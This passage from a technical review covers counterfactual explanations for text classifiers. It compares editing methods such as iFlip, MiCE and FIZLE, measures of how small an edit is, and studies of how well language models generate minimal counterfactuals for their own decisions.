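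The counterfactuals were reasonably natural. Three people rated 50 film reviews and their counterfactuals from 1 to 5 on whether each text was a film review. The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a text can be recognizable as a film review without being well written. One published example changes "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" to "never entertaining".

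### Prompting a language model

A newer approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model for the edit instead of training an editor. The language model explains a separate classifier rather than its own output. The simplest method, FIZLE, asks only for a minimal edit that changes the class. Another method, CGG, also lists the quarter of the words that mattered most to the classifier and gives the language model some worked examples.

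Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, observe that a single attempt often fails to change the class. Their method, iFlip, works in a loop:

1. The language model receives the text, its current class and the target class, and writes an edit.
2. The classifier is run on the edit. If it returns the target class, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times.

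The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of important words, or the language model's written advice about its own edit. A combined version uses all three.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested iFlip with three open language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. The classifiers, which were versions of a smaller language model called BERT, labelled IMDB film reviews, news items from the AG News collection, and pairs of sentences from SNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

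Averaged over all settings, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher than the baselines', and its similarity to the original text was 4.95% lower. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% would count as a gain of 100%. Similarity is the cosine similarity of the texts' meanings, with a maximum of 1. Because it measures meaning rather than the number of words changed, an edit that rephrases a whole sentence can still score highly.

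### The trade-off on news items

Similarity falls much more on AG News, where the classes are world news, sport, business, and science and technology, than it does on average. The table shows results for the two larger language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. Causal What-Ifs is a baseline in which the language model repeatedly reviews its own edit without outside feedback.

| Method | Flip rate, Llama | Similarity, Llama | Flip rate, Qwen | Similarity, Qwen |
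|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 41.6% | 0.707 | 16.4% | 0.864 |
| CGG | 52.6% | 0.694 | 36.4% | 0.697 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 63.6% | 0.461 | 43.6% | 0.570 |
| iFlip, written advice | 90.0% | 0.527 | 73.2% | 0.536 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 97.5% | 0.460 | 97.5% | 0.465 |

With Qwen, moving from FIZLE to iFlip with written advice raises the flip rate from 16.4% to 73.2% but lowers similarity by 38%. With Llama, however, iFlip with written advice has both a higher flip rate and higher similarity than Causal What-Ifs.

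The similarity scores exaggerate FIZLE's advantage if they are used to measure how small its valid edits are. The score compares an edit with the original even when the edit is invalid, so a method can score well by making changes too small to work. With Qwen, 84% of FIZLE's edits failed. A fairer test would compare edits only on inputs where both methods succeed.

The published flip rates also count any change of class, even if the new class is not the target. This makes no difference for film reviews, which have only two classes. But in one SNLI example, iFlip was meant to produce a contradiction and produced an entailment instead.

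A valid counterfactual may keep little of the original text, as an example from AG News shows. The original reports that the mining company Gold Fields won an appeal in its fight against a $7.1 billion takeover, and the classifier labels it as business. After one refinement, iFlip produced a version that the classifier labels as world news. In it, Gold Fields wins a "global appeal to address international concerns", which prompts discussion at the United Nations. The new version omits the takeover, the rival company and the price.

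### Where the gain comes from

Much of iFlip's gain comes from repeated attempts, whatever the feedback. With the smallest language model, OLMo 2, FIZLE flipped 30.8% of news items, while a version of iFlip that made repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74.2%. Listing the words that mattered most to the classifier, as measured by Shapley values, raised this to 80.2%, but listing randomly chosen words was nearly as good, at 79.4%. Written advice gave 73.5%, slightly less than no feedback.

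Repeated refinement seems to matter little on film reviews. iFlip with OLMo 2 needed an average of 0.13 refinements per review, so most of its first attempts must have succeeded. FIZLE, which makes only one attempt, flipped 58.5% of reviews with the same language model. Most of the difference between the two methods' results probably comes from how they word their first request.

Feedback was more useful for SNLI. When iFlip edited the first sentence of each pair, the flip rate rose from 50.8% without feedback to 63.8% with written advice. With random words as feedback, it was even higher, at 67.2%, so the benefit may come from prompting the language model to try something different.

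The edits also worked fairly well on a second classifier, which iFlip had not consulted. Of the news edits that Llama wrote with written advice, 78.2% changed this classifier's output, compared with 90.0% for the one iFlip had consulted. This suggests that most of the edits changed the apparent topic of the text rather than merely exploiting a peculiarity of one classifier.

### Stopping at the first valid edit

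The standard form of iFlip stops at the first valid edit. The published prompts include instructions for making a valid edit smaller while keeping its class, but the standard loop ends before using them.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested the effect of running the loop for more rounds. With OLMo 2 and the classifier's confidence as feedback, the flip rate on film reviews fell from 96.4% to 67.7%, because later rounds undid valid edits. Similarity to the original text also fell, from 0.809 to 0.774. On news items, the flip rate fell with every kind of feedback, while similarity rose slightly with some kinds and fell slightly with others.

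In one SNLI example, the original pair describes a man making designs in the dirt, and the target label is contradiction. The second round changes one sentence to describe a man cleaning a carpet indoors, which makes the pair a contradiction. The third round adds back a man making designs outside, and the pair is no longer a contradiction.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus conclude that stopping early is essential and that further refinement does not help in practice, but their experiment shows only that the last edit in a long loop is often worse than an earlier one. A program could instead return the smallest valid edit found in any round. Extra rounds would then take time, but they could not lower the flip rate or make the final edit larger.

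### What the raters were asked

Wang, Wang and Feldhus also asked three people to rate edits of ten news items, on scales from 1 to 6.

| Method | Completeness | Overall satisfaction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip, written advice | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The preference for iFlip is large, but the study is very small, and none of the scales measures the size of the edit. The instructions also put small edits at a disadvantage. In one example, changing "this quarter" to "this sports quarter" in a report on company profits makes the classifier label the report as sport. The instructions suggest a completeness score of 1 or 2, because the text is still about business. Yet the edit is valid, adds only one word, and shows that a single word can outweigh the rest of the report in the classifier's decision.

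The raters were therefore judging whether the new text deserved its new label. This is a reasonable test, particularly for edits that will serve as training data, but it favours edits that rewrite the topic thoroughly. The study does not show that people learn more about a classifier from such edits.

### Changing the representation instead of the words

Some changes to a text can't be worded naturally. For example, a text may indicate a person's gender or ethnicity through many small cues, and there may be no sensible version that differs only in that attribute. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) avoids this problem by changing the classifier's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers computed by a model such as BERT.

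They split this representation into two parts. One part, *x*∥, contains all the information about the attribute that a linear model could use. The other, *x*⊥, contains the rest. If the attribute has *k* possible values, *x*∥ takes up only *k* − 1 dimensions out of what are usually hundreds. To change the attribute to a value *z*, they leave *x*⊥ as it is and replace *x*∥ with

**W**(*z*) *x*⊥ + **b**(*z*)

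where **W**(*z*) and **b**(*z*) come from a linear regression on real texts that have the value *z*. The formula predicts what *x*∥ would normally be for a text with that value and the same *x*⊥.

Suppose each part is a single number, with *x*⊥ = 3 and *x*∥ = −2 for a text about a man. If the regression on texts about women gives **W** = 0.5 and **b** = 1, the new *x*∥ is 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5, so the representation changes from (3, −2) to (3, 2.5). If the classifier's output is different for the new representation, its decision depended on the information that changed.

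Lemberger and Saillenfest call this intervention minimally disruptive because it preserves everything not linearly related to the attribute. This minimality differs from MiCE's because the user chooses the attribute rather than the target class, then sees whether the class changes.

The method takes little computation, since it needs only a projection and a regression, and it can be applied when no suitable rewording exists. But its output is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so it can show that a classifier relies on gender but not which words conveyed it. It also leaves any information about the attribute that only a non-linear model could detect, and a neural classifier may still use that information.

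## Checking how small a text edit is

An editor can return a valid edit without showing that a smaller one would have failed. Judging the edit requires measuring its size and checking whether it needed to be that large. The common measures can rank the same edits differently, and none shows whether a smaller valid edit exists. Two quick tests can reveal some oversized edits, but an edit that passes both may still be larger than necessary.

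### Words, grammar and meaning

The survey by Wang and colleagues lists three kinds of measure for the size of a text edit. The first is word-level edit distance, usually divided by the length of the text. The second is the edit distance between parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. This distance is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. The third is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, the vectors that represent the texts' meanings.

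When a tree labels each word only by its part of speech, such as noun or verb, replacing "liked" in "I liked the film" with another verb gives a tree edit distance of zero.

| Rewrite | Word edits | Divided by original length | Divided by longer length | Tree edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hated the film | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| I did not like the film | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 |
| I really enjoyed that movie | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |

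The negation is closer to the original than the paraphrase is by edit distance. It is farther by tree distance because it adds both "did" and "not", whereas the paraphrase adds only an adverb.

The score also depends on the divisor. Ross and colleagues divide by the length of the original text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, divide by the length of the longer text, which makes insertions count for less. With their divisor, the negation's three edits score 0.5, the same as the two substitutions in "I hated that film".

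### What sentence embeddings miss

A measure of meaning should rank a paraphrase closer to the original than a negation, because only the paraphrase keeps the meaning. Sentence embeddings often fail this test. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the paraphrase's similarity to the headline 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and one of them scored the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. The ninth model scored both 0.95.

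That headline is a harder case than most. In a larger set of sentence pairs, Cao found that the models placed a sentence closer to one that people had rated as nearly equivalent (0.8 or above) than to its negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

The problem also appears with antonyms and in longer sentences. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, expected antonyms and negations to move a sentence's embedding further than synonyms do, but no model clearly showed this. They suggest the models failed to capture a single changed word because the sentences shared so many others. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" after "may" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating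 the sentence gave 0.98.

Embedding similarity is therefore a poor measure of how many words a reader has to compare. Even a perfect measure of meaning would penalize counterfactuals for film reviews, because they usually have to reverse the reviewer's opinion. Edit distance is a better measure of how much the text has changed, while embeddings are more useful for checking that the edit has kept to the original topic.

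The two measures can also rank real editors differently. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten open language models to edit texts so that the models' own classifications would change. They report embedding similarity and closeness, which is 1 minus the normalized edit distance. On film reviews, with a plain prompt, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.752 for closeness and 0.852 for similarity, while one with 8 billion scored 0.700 and 0.930. The smaller model therefore made smaller edits by word count, but the larger one stayed closer in meaning. Kalyvas and colleagues add that neither score implies that an edit is the smallest possible.

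### Why size alone does not show optimality

Some texts need larger edits than others. A long review that attacks the plot, the acting and the music may need at least 40 words changed, while a short review may need only one, so even a two-word edit would be larger than necessary. For this reason, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* that an editor's average edit size alone gives no information about whether its edits are optimal. A high average could come from a weak editor or from texts that need large edits.

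To show that the editor is at fault, we need a smaller valid edit that also follows the editor's own rules. TextFooler, for example, attacks classifiers by replacing words only with synonyms. Replacing "love" with "hate" might change the class with a single edit, but TextFooler could not have made that change, so it does not count as a missed solution.

### Feeding the edited text back

Filandrianos and colleagues found a way to get a smaller edit without searching for one. They run the editor on the edited text to change the class again. The editor could restore the original text, so its second edit should be no larger than its first.

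Suppose an editor changes three words to turn a positive review, A, into a negative one, B. It then changes five words of B to produce a positive review, C. Restoring A would have taken only three changes, so the edit from B to C was at least two words larger than necessary. The formula for this excess, which Filandrianos and colleagues call inconsistency, is

inc(*f*, *x*) = max(0, *d*(*f*(*f*(*x*)), *f*(*x*)) − *d*(*f*(*x*), *x*))

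where *x* is the original text, *f*(*x*) is the editor's output and *d* is the distance. The result shows a fault in the second edit. It does not show whether the first edit, from A to B, was minimal.

The argument assumes that the distance is symmetric, meaning that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Edit distance is symmetric because a deletion undoes an insertion and one substitution undoes another. The argument also assumes that the editor can reverse its own edits. An editor that can only delete words could not restore A, so a larger second edit would not be evidence against it.

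The test also requires the first edit to have changed the class. Otherwise A and B have the same class, and returning to A would not be a valid counterfactual. In addition, the editor must be allowed to target A's class when it edits B.

### Results for three editors

Filandrianos and colleagues tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler on 500 IMDb film reviews and on a collection of newsgroup posts. They repeatedly fed each text back into the editor and averaged the excess over the steps. The table shows the excess, measured in words, and the flip rate for the first edit.

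| Dataset and measure | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, excess at first step | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 |
| IMDb, average over two steps | 5.95 | 4.65 | 0.33 |
| IMDb, average over nine steps | 4.73 | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| IMDb, flip rate | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| Newsgroups, excess at first step | 11.11 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Newsgroups, average over two steps | 7.97 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| Newsgroups, average over nine steps | 6.11 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
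| Newsgroups, flip rate | 87% | 77% | 79% |

The clearest evidence comes from MiCE on IMDb. IMDb has only two classes and MiCE changed the class of every review, so the original review was always a valid answer to the second request. The average excess of 0.86 words therefore proves that some of the second edits were too large, but this excess is small compared with the roughly 40 words that MiCE changed in a typical review in the original experiments.

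The excess is much larger at the next step. The two-step figure averages the first two comparisons, so the second comparison alone must have averaged about 11 words. MiCE needed many more changes to move a review away from its original class again than it had just needed to bring it back. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that traces of the original review survive the first edit and make the return easier. In one of their examples, MiCE left several favourable phrases in a positive review unchanged.

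The figure of 11.11 for newsgroup posts is harder to interpret because MiCE must reach the class that the classifier ranks second. If that class for the edited post is not the original post's class, restoring the original would not meet this requirement, and a larger edit may have been unavoidable. Filandrianos and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's task is therefore harder than that of the other two editors, which may aim for any new class.

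Polyjuice illustrates a different weakness of the test, which can miss a wasteful second edit if the first was also wasteful. Polyjuice removed more than 70% of the text in 83% of its first two rounds of edits to the IMDb reviews. If an editor cuts 150 words from a 200-word review, the test records excess only if the next edit makes more than 150 changes to the remaining 50 words.

TextFooler's scores are close to zero, but it failed to change the class of 38% of the IMDb reviews. When none of an editor's candidates changed the class, Filandrianos and colleagues kept the smallest one and continued. For those reviews, the original was not a valid counterfactual for the edited text, so the comparison doesn't measure minimality.

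Even when every condition holds, a score of zero does not prove that an edit is minimal. Suppose an editor needs to change three words in each direction but always changes two more. Both edits have size five, so the excess is zero. The test compares the editor only with itself, so it cannot detect waste that is the same in both directions.

### Undoing one change at a time

A more direct check is to test a single edit for unnecessary changes. This involves aligning the original and edited texts, listing the changes, then undoing one and running the classifier again. If the classifier still predicts the target class, that change was unnecessary and stays undone; otherwise it is restored. The process repeats until undoing any one of the remaining changes would lose the target class.

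*CEval* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), a benchmark for text counterfactuals, includes an example where this check would be useful. Several editing methods were given a short review that called a film "terrible" and "pure trash" and said the writer had seen it 17 years earlier. GBDA, which began as a method for attacking classifiers, replaced "terrible" with "complicated" and made several other edits, including changing "17" to "30". The number seems irrelevant, and running the classifier once more with "17" restored would show whether that edit was needed.

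MiCE changed only two words of the same review, replacing "terrible" with "pretty" and "trash" with "genius". The only smaller parts of this edit are the two individual replacements, so two runs of the classifier, one with each replacement alone, would be enough to determine whether the edit is irreducible.

With three or more changes, undoing them one at a time can miss a smaller solution. Suppose an editor turns "The film was dull" into "The film was never not gripping", and the classifier understands double negatives. Undoing "never" leaves "not gripping", undoing "not" leaves "never gripping", and undoing "gripping" leaves "never not dull". All three are negative, so every change seems necessary. But replacing "dull" with "gripping" is enough on its own.

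Confirming that no smaller set of an edit's changes would also flip the prediction requires testing every combination of them. An edit with three changes has six smaller combinations, but one with 40 has about a trillion. Undoing 40 changes one at a time takes only 40 classifier runs for the first pass, compared with the 420 candidates that MiCE may produce in a full search. This check can remove obviously unnecessary changes, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining edit is irreducible.

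The result also depends on what counts as one change. If an editor has replaced "trash" with "a masterpiece", undoing only part of the replacement could leave a fragment that affects the classifier unpredictably. Treating the whole phrase as one change avoids this, but the check may then miss an unnecessary word within the phrase.

### Averages that leave out failures

Benchmarks usually report an average edit size for each method. If the average covers only successful edits, a method can improve its score by failing on difficult texts, because the larger edits those texts tend to need are left out.

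| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy texts | flips all, changing 2 words each | flips all, changing 3 words each |
| 50 hard texts | flips all, changing 10 words each | flips none |
| Average over each method's successful edits | 6 words | 3 words |
| Average over texts that both methods flip | 2 words | 3 words |

Method B's edits appear half as large as Method A's, although Method B does worse on every text. Comparing the methods only on texts that both flip corrects the ranking but leaves out the hard texts. Another option is to count how many texts each method flips within a given number of word changes. Within three words, each method flips 50 texts. Within ten, Method A flips 100 and Method B still flips 50.

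Including failed edits in the average creates the opposite problem by favoring edits that are too small to work, as it did for FIZLE on news items. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which introduced FIZLE, reports that a baseline called CheckList had an average normalized edit distance of 0.013 on IMDb but changed the class of only 2.6% of the reviews. Another baseline, BAE, had a distance of 0.044 and changed 79.6%. Both had an embedding similarity of 0.99, so that measure did not distinguish them.

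The formula for closeness that Kalyvas and colleagues use does not exclude failures either, so a ranking by closeness alone can favour a model that almost never produces a counterfactual. When they told a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to identify the important words before editing, its closeness on film reviews rose from 0.504 to 0.826, but its flip rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%. With a plain prompt, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters had a lower closeness, 0.780, but flipped 94% of its classifications.

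Selection can also affect comparisons between two prompts for the same model. When Mayne and colleagues asked language models for minimal changes to income records, average validity fell from 97% to 36%, and the valid edits were smaller than before. Part of that reduction in size may be due to the loss of harder cases. Filtering creates a similar bias in measures of fluency. Wang and colleagues warn that methods that discard awkward sentences before evaluation often score better than those that keep all their output.

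### What the benchmarks show

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five methods on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier predicts whether the sentence answers the question. Similarity in the table is 1 minus the normalized edit distance. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, so a lower value suggests more natural wording.

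| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, one prompt | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

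HotFlip and CLOSS both use the classifier's gradients to choose replacements. HotFlip considers any word in the vocabulary, while CLOSS considers only words that a language model rates as plausible in the context. Guided FIZLE prompts a language model to list the important words and then edit some of them.

On QNLI, CLOSS has both the highest flip rate and the smallest edits. Its smaller edits are hard to attribute to selection, because it succeeded on nearly every example. On SST-2, HotFlip's edits are smaller on average, but it failed on 37% of the sentences, while CLOSS failed on 4%. We can't tell from these averages which method makes smaller edits to the same sentence. McAleese and Keane also limited both methods to changing at most 30% of the tokens, so a sentence that needed a larger edit counted as a failure.

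The language-model methods generally produced more natural text. On SST-2, their less similar edits tended to have lower perplexity, which McAleese and Keane attribute to the models' freedom to rewrite the sentence. Rewriting more of a text can make it more fluent, so a fluency score does not show that an edit was small.

Nguyen and colleagues compared four methods against human editors, using 488 film reviews and the SNLI collection of sentence pairs. They report distance only for edits that changed the class. CREST resembles MiCE but trains a separate model to choose which words to replace.

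| Editor | IMDb flip rate | IMDb distance | SNLI flip rate | SNLI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, simple prompt | 66% | 0.23 | 34% | 0.58 |
| MiCE | 99% | 0.20 | 85% | 0.47 |
| GBDA | 97% | 0.25 | 94% | 0.47 |
| CREST | 71% | 0.33 | 39% | 0.32 |
| Crowdworkers | 81% | 0.16 | 75% | 0.41 |
| Experts | 84% | 0.14 | not tested | not tested |

CREST has the smallest average distance on SNLI, smaller even than the crowdworkers', but the average covers only the 39% of pairs that it flipped. Flipping few pairs does not guarantee a small average, since Llama 2 flipped even fewer SNLI pairs than CREST and had the largest distance. On IMDb, CREST has the largest distance.

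The experts' edits to film reviews were smaller than MiCE's (0.14 versus 0.20). Some of this gap may come from the reviews that the experts failed to flip. Ross and colleagues found a narrower gap on reviews that both people and MiCE had flipped, although they used a different classifier.

CEval also records how far each edit moved the classifier's probability. Only MiCE often produced texts near the decision boundary, while most edits by other methods moved the probability almost to the opposite extreme. Those edits were not necessarily too large. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the classifier was overconfident, in which case changing a single word can move the probability from one extreme to the other.

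Wang, Wang and Feldhus report only embedding similarity in their more recent iFlip experiments, so the number of changed words is unknown. When OLMo 2 edited the first sentence of each SNLI pair, the CGG baseline flipped 16.9% of pairs at a similarity of 0.882. iFlip with written advice flipped nearly four times as many at almost the same similarity, 0.879, but either method could have changed more words than the other.

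## Asking a language model for its own minimal counterfactual

A language model can both classify a text and edit it, so someone who gets a decision from a chatbot can ask it what would have had to be different. The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, an altered input that the model writes to explain its own output. Undoing changes or feeding the edited text back to the model can expose some oversized edits, but neither check finds the closest valid counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues found it for self-generated counterfactuals by using inputs so simple that they could test every one.

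### The procedure

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced the basic test, which has three steps:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. A prompt asks the model to edit the text so that it would give a different answer.
3. The model classifies the edited text in a new conversation that contains neither of the first two steps.

The edit is valid if the model now gives the answer that step 2 asked for. Madsen and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

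The new conversation matters because the prompt in step 2 usually names the target answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured the difference with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. With a prompt that simply asked for the edit, at most 13% of any model's edits to school maths problems were valid when checked in a new conversation. When the earlier steps stayed in the conversation, the figures rose to between 17% and 86%, with one model going from 0% to 86%. The edited problems were the same, so the extra text must have influenced the answers.

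In one math problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, and later additions bring it to 16 pounds. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26.

Maths is a hard case because the edit has to produce one particular number. A second prompt, which had the model first identify what in the problem had led to its answer, raised one model's rate of valid edits from 0% to more than 70%, but the other six were at 10% or below. On single sentences from film reviews, where there are only two classes, six of the seven models produced valid edits at least 84% of the time with the simple prompt. But the average valid edit changed between 42% and 80% of the text, depending on the model. Dehghanighobadi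 and colleagues could not tell how much of that change was necessary, because they did not know the closest counterfactual for any sentence.

### Testing every possible input

There are too many possible sentences to test them all, so Mayne and colleagues, including Chris Russell from the 2017 paper, used small tables in which each feature has only a few possible values. They wrote each row out in words, such as a sentence giving a person's age followed by one giving their education. This lets the model read and answer in ordinary language.

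| Data | Question for the model | Features and number of values | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000? | age (80), education (24) | 1,920 |
| House prices | Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? | area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | age (11), sex (2), blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

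Each model classified every input, which gave a complete record of its decisions. The closest counterfactual for a given input is the nearest input in that record that received the other answer. The record also shows whether an edit is valid. The model doesn't have to be right about incomes or house prices, because the explanation concerns its decisions.

They measured distance with Gower's distance, which averages each feature's change as a share of its range. The *excess distance* of a valid edit *x*′ is

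*d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

where *x* is the original input and *x*\* is the closest counterfactual. It is 0 if the edit is as close as possible, and it can't exceed 1, the distance between opposite corners of the table.

Suppose a model puts a 25-year-old with a bachelor's degree in the lower income class, and the closest counterfactual is the same person at 28. Ages span 79 years, so the smallest distance is (3/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.02. If the model gives a 40-year-old with a master's degree, one step up the education scale, as its counterfactual, the distance is (15/79 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.12. The excess distance is about 0.10.

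Unlike the excess that Filandrianos and colleagues measured, this compares each edit with the true minimum.

### Large valid edits and small invalid ones

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models under two prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked for revised data that would have changed the model's answer, without mentioning the size of the change. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such change, which should "fall just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained Gower's distance. The table shows the average over the seven models and the results for OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them. Excess distances are given only for valid edits.

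| Data and prompt | Valid, average | Excess distance, average | Valid, o3 | Excess distance, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, plain | 97% | 0.13 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Income, minimal | 36% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices, plain | 96% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.42 |
| House prices, minimal | 20% | 0.03 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease, plain | 98% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Heart disease, minimal | 27% | 0.02 | 32% | 0.02 |

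With the plain prompt, o3's counterfactuals always changed its own answer, but on the heart data they overshot the closest counterfactual by half the span of the data. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1,500,000, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the table (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors), which is the mansion from the opening section. The plain prompt did not ask for a small change, so these results show what a user can expect without asking for one.

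Asking for the smallest change caused the opposite problem, with most edits now too small to change the answer. This is arguably worse, because it makes the explanation false. A doctor might wrongly conclude from a model's explanation that the model would have rated a patient as low risk at a slightly lower blood pressure.

The models found a closest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases with the plain prompt and 14.9% with the minimal one. With the minimal prompt, about 28% of edits were valid on average, so slightly more than half of the valid edits were as close as possible. Mayne and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than skill: the models made small edits almost everywhere, and these succeeded when the original happened to be near the boundary. The minimal prompt did not help every model. On the income data, the larger of two DeepSeek models found the closest counterfactual 19.7% of the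 time with the plain prompt and 4.2% with the minimal one.

### Distance, wording and unstable boundaries

The results might depend on Gower's distance, so Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with three others: the weighted Manhattan distance, a normalized Euclidean distance, and one based on sentence embeddings. Every edit was valid with the plain prompt. With the minimal prompt, between 12% and 15% were valid, whichever distance they used. The valid edits were always closer with the minimal prompt. (The article describes this as a test on house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match those for income.)

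Rewording the prompts made little difference either. Mayne and colleagues used o3 to write 20 versions of each prompt and ran them all with Llama on the house data. None of them produced edits that were both valid and close to minimal.

A more basic worry is that a language model may have no fixed decision boundary, because its answers can vary between runs and with small changes in wording. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that the test used by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues is sound only for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise argues that a single run should not be used to decide whether a model's explanation of itself is accurate.

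To test whether an unstable decision boundary could explain the failures, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama the income question in 50 different wordings and increased the randomness of its answers. Its decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that had failed in the main experiment, 91.4% also failed under all 50 wordings. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of the failures, at least for this model and dataset.

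The models might also have been unable to calculate the distance. In a multiple-choice test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house. The models trained to reason at length before answering scored between 98% and 100%, while the others scored between 58% and 72%. Poor arithmetic may have held back the weaker models, but o3 answered all 1,000 questions correctly and still failed to find most of the closest counterfactuals.

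### Predicting one's own answer

To find a close valid edit without outside help, a model has to predict how it would classify inputs it has not yet been asked about. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model wrote before proposing its edits to the house data. None contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer. The texts covered what usually makes houses expensive, and often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that DeepSeek could not examine.

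Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, predict its own answer in a new conversation, make the edit smaller or larger based on that prediction, and repeat this for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. Its predictions were often wrong. In one case, the model had to bring a 10,000-square-foot house below $1,500,000. It worked out that cutting 500 square feet was the smallest available change, then simply judged that this would probably be enough.

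They suggest that ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn this skill, because it rewards predicting text and solving problems but never predicting what the model itself would say in a separate conversation.

### Ten models on reviews and inference

Kalyvas and colleagues (September 2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about larger models. They tested four Llama and six Qwen models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one text follows from another. Both tasks had two possible answers. Flip rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

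That average obscures how much more added size helped small models than large ones. With a plain prompt, Llama's flip rate on film reviews rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, or about 26 points per doubling. From 8 billion to 70 billion, it rose only to 82%, or less than 1 point per doubling. Qwen's flip rate on reviews was 92% at 32 billion parameters and 94% at 72 billion.

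Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the edit. The plain prompt gave the model the text and its label. The chat-history prompt kept the original classification in the same conversation. With the rationale prompt, they first asked the model to list the words behind its decision, then to change only a minimal set of them. In all three, the model classified the edited text separately.

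The table shows the published results averaged over both tasks. Edit distance is divided by the length of the longer text. The last column shows how many of the changes fell within passages that people marked as evidence for the correct label.

| Prompt | Flip rate, all models | Flip rate, Qwen 14B and larger | Edit distance | Changes within marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 90% | 0.25 | 40% |
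| Chat history | 65% | 91% | 0.24 | 43% |
| Rationale | 63% | 84% | 0.20 | 46% |

Asking for a rationale made the edits smaller and brought them closer to what people considered important. Kalyvas and colleagues say that it also made the edits less faithful, meaning that they flipped the model's answer less often. This is true compared with the chat-history prompt, but compared with the plain prompt, average faithfulness across all models hardly changed, and the clear losses were among the larger Qwen models. The words those models listed may have looked convincing to a person but left out something that affected the decision. Smaller edits may also have been less likely to succeed.

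### Why the studies disagree about stronger models

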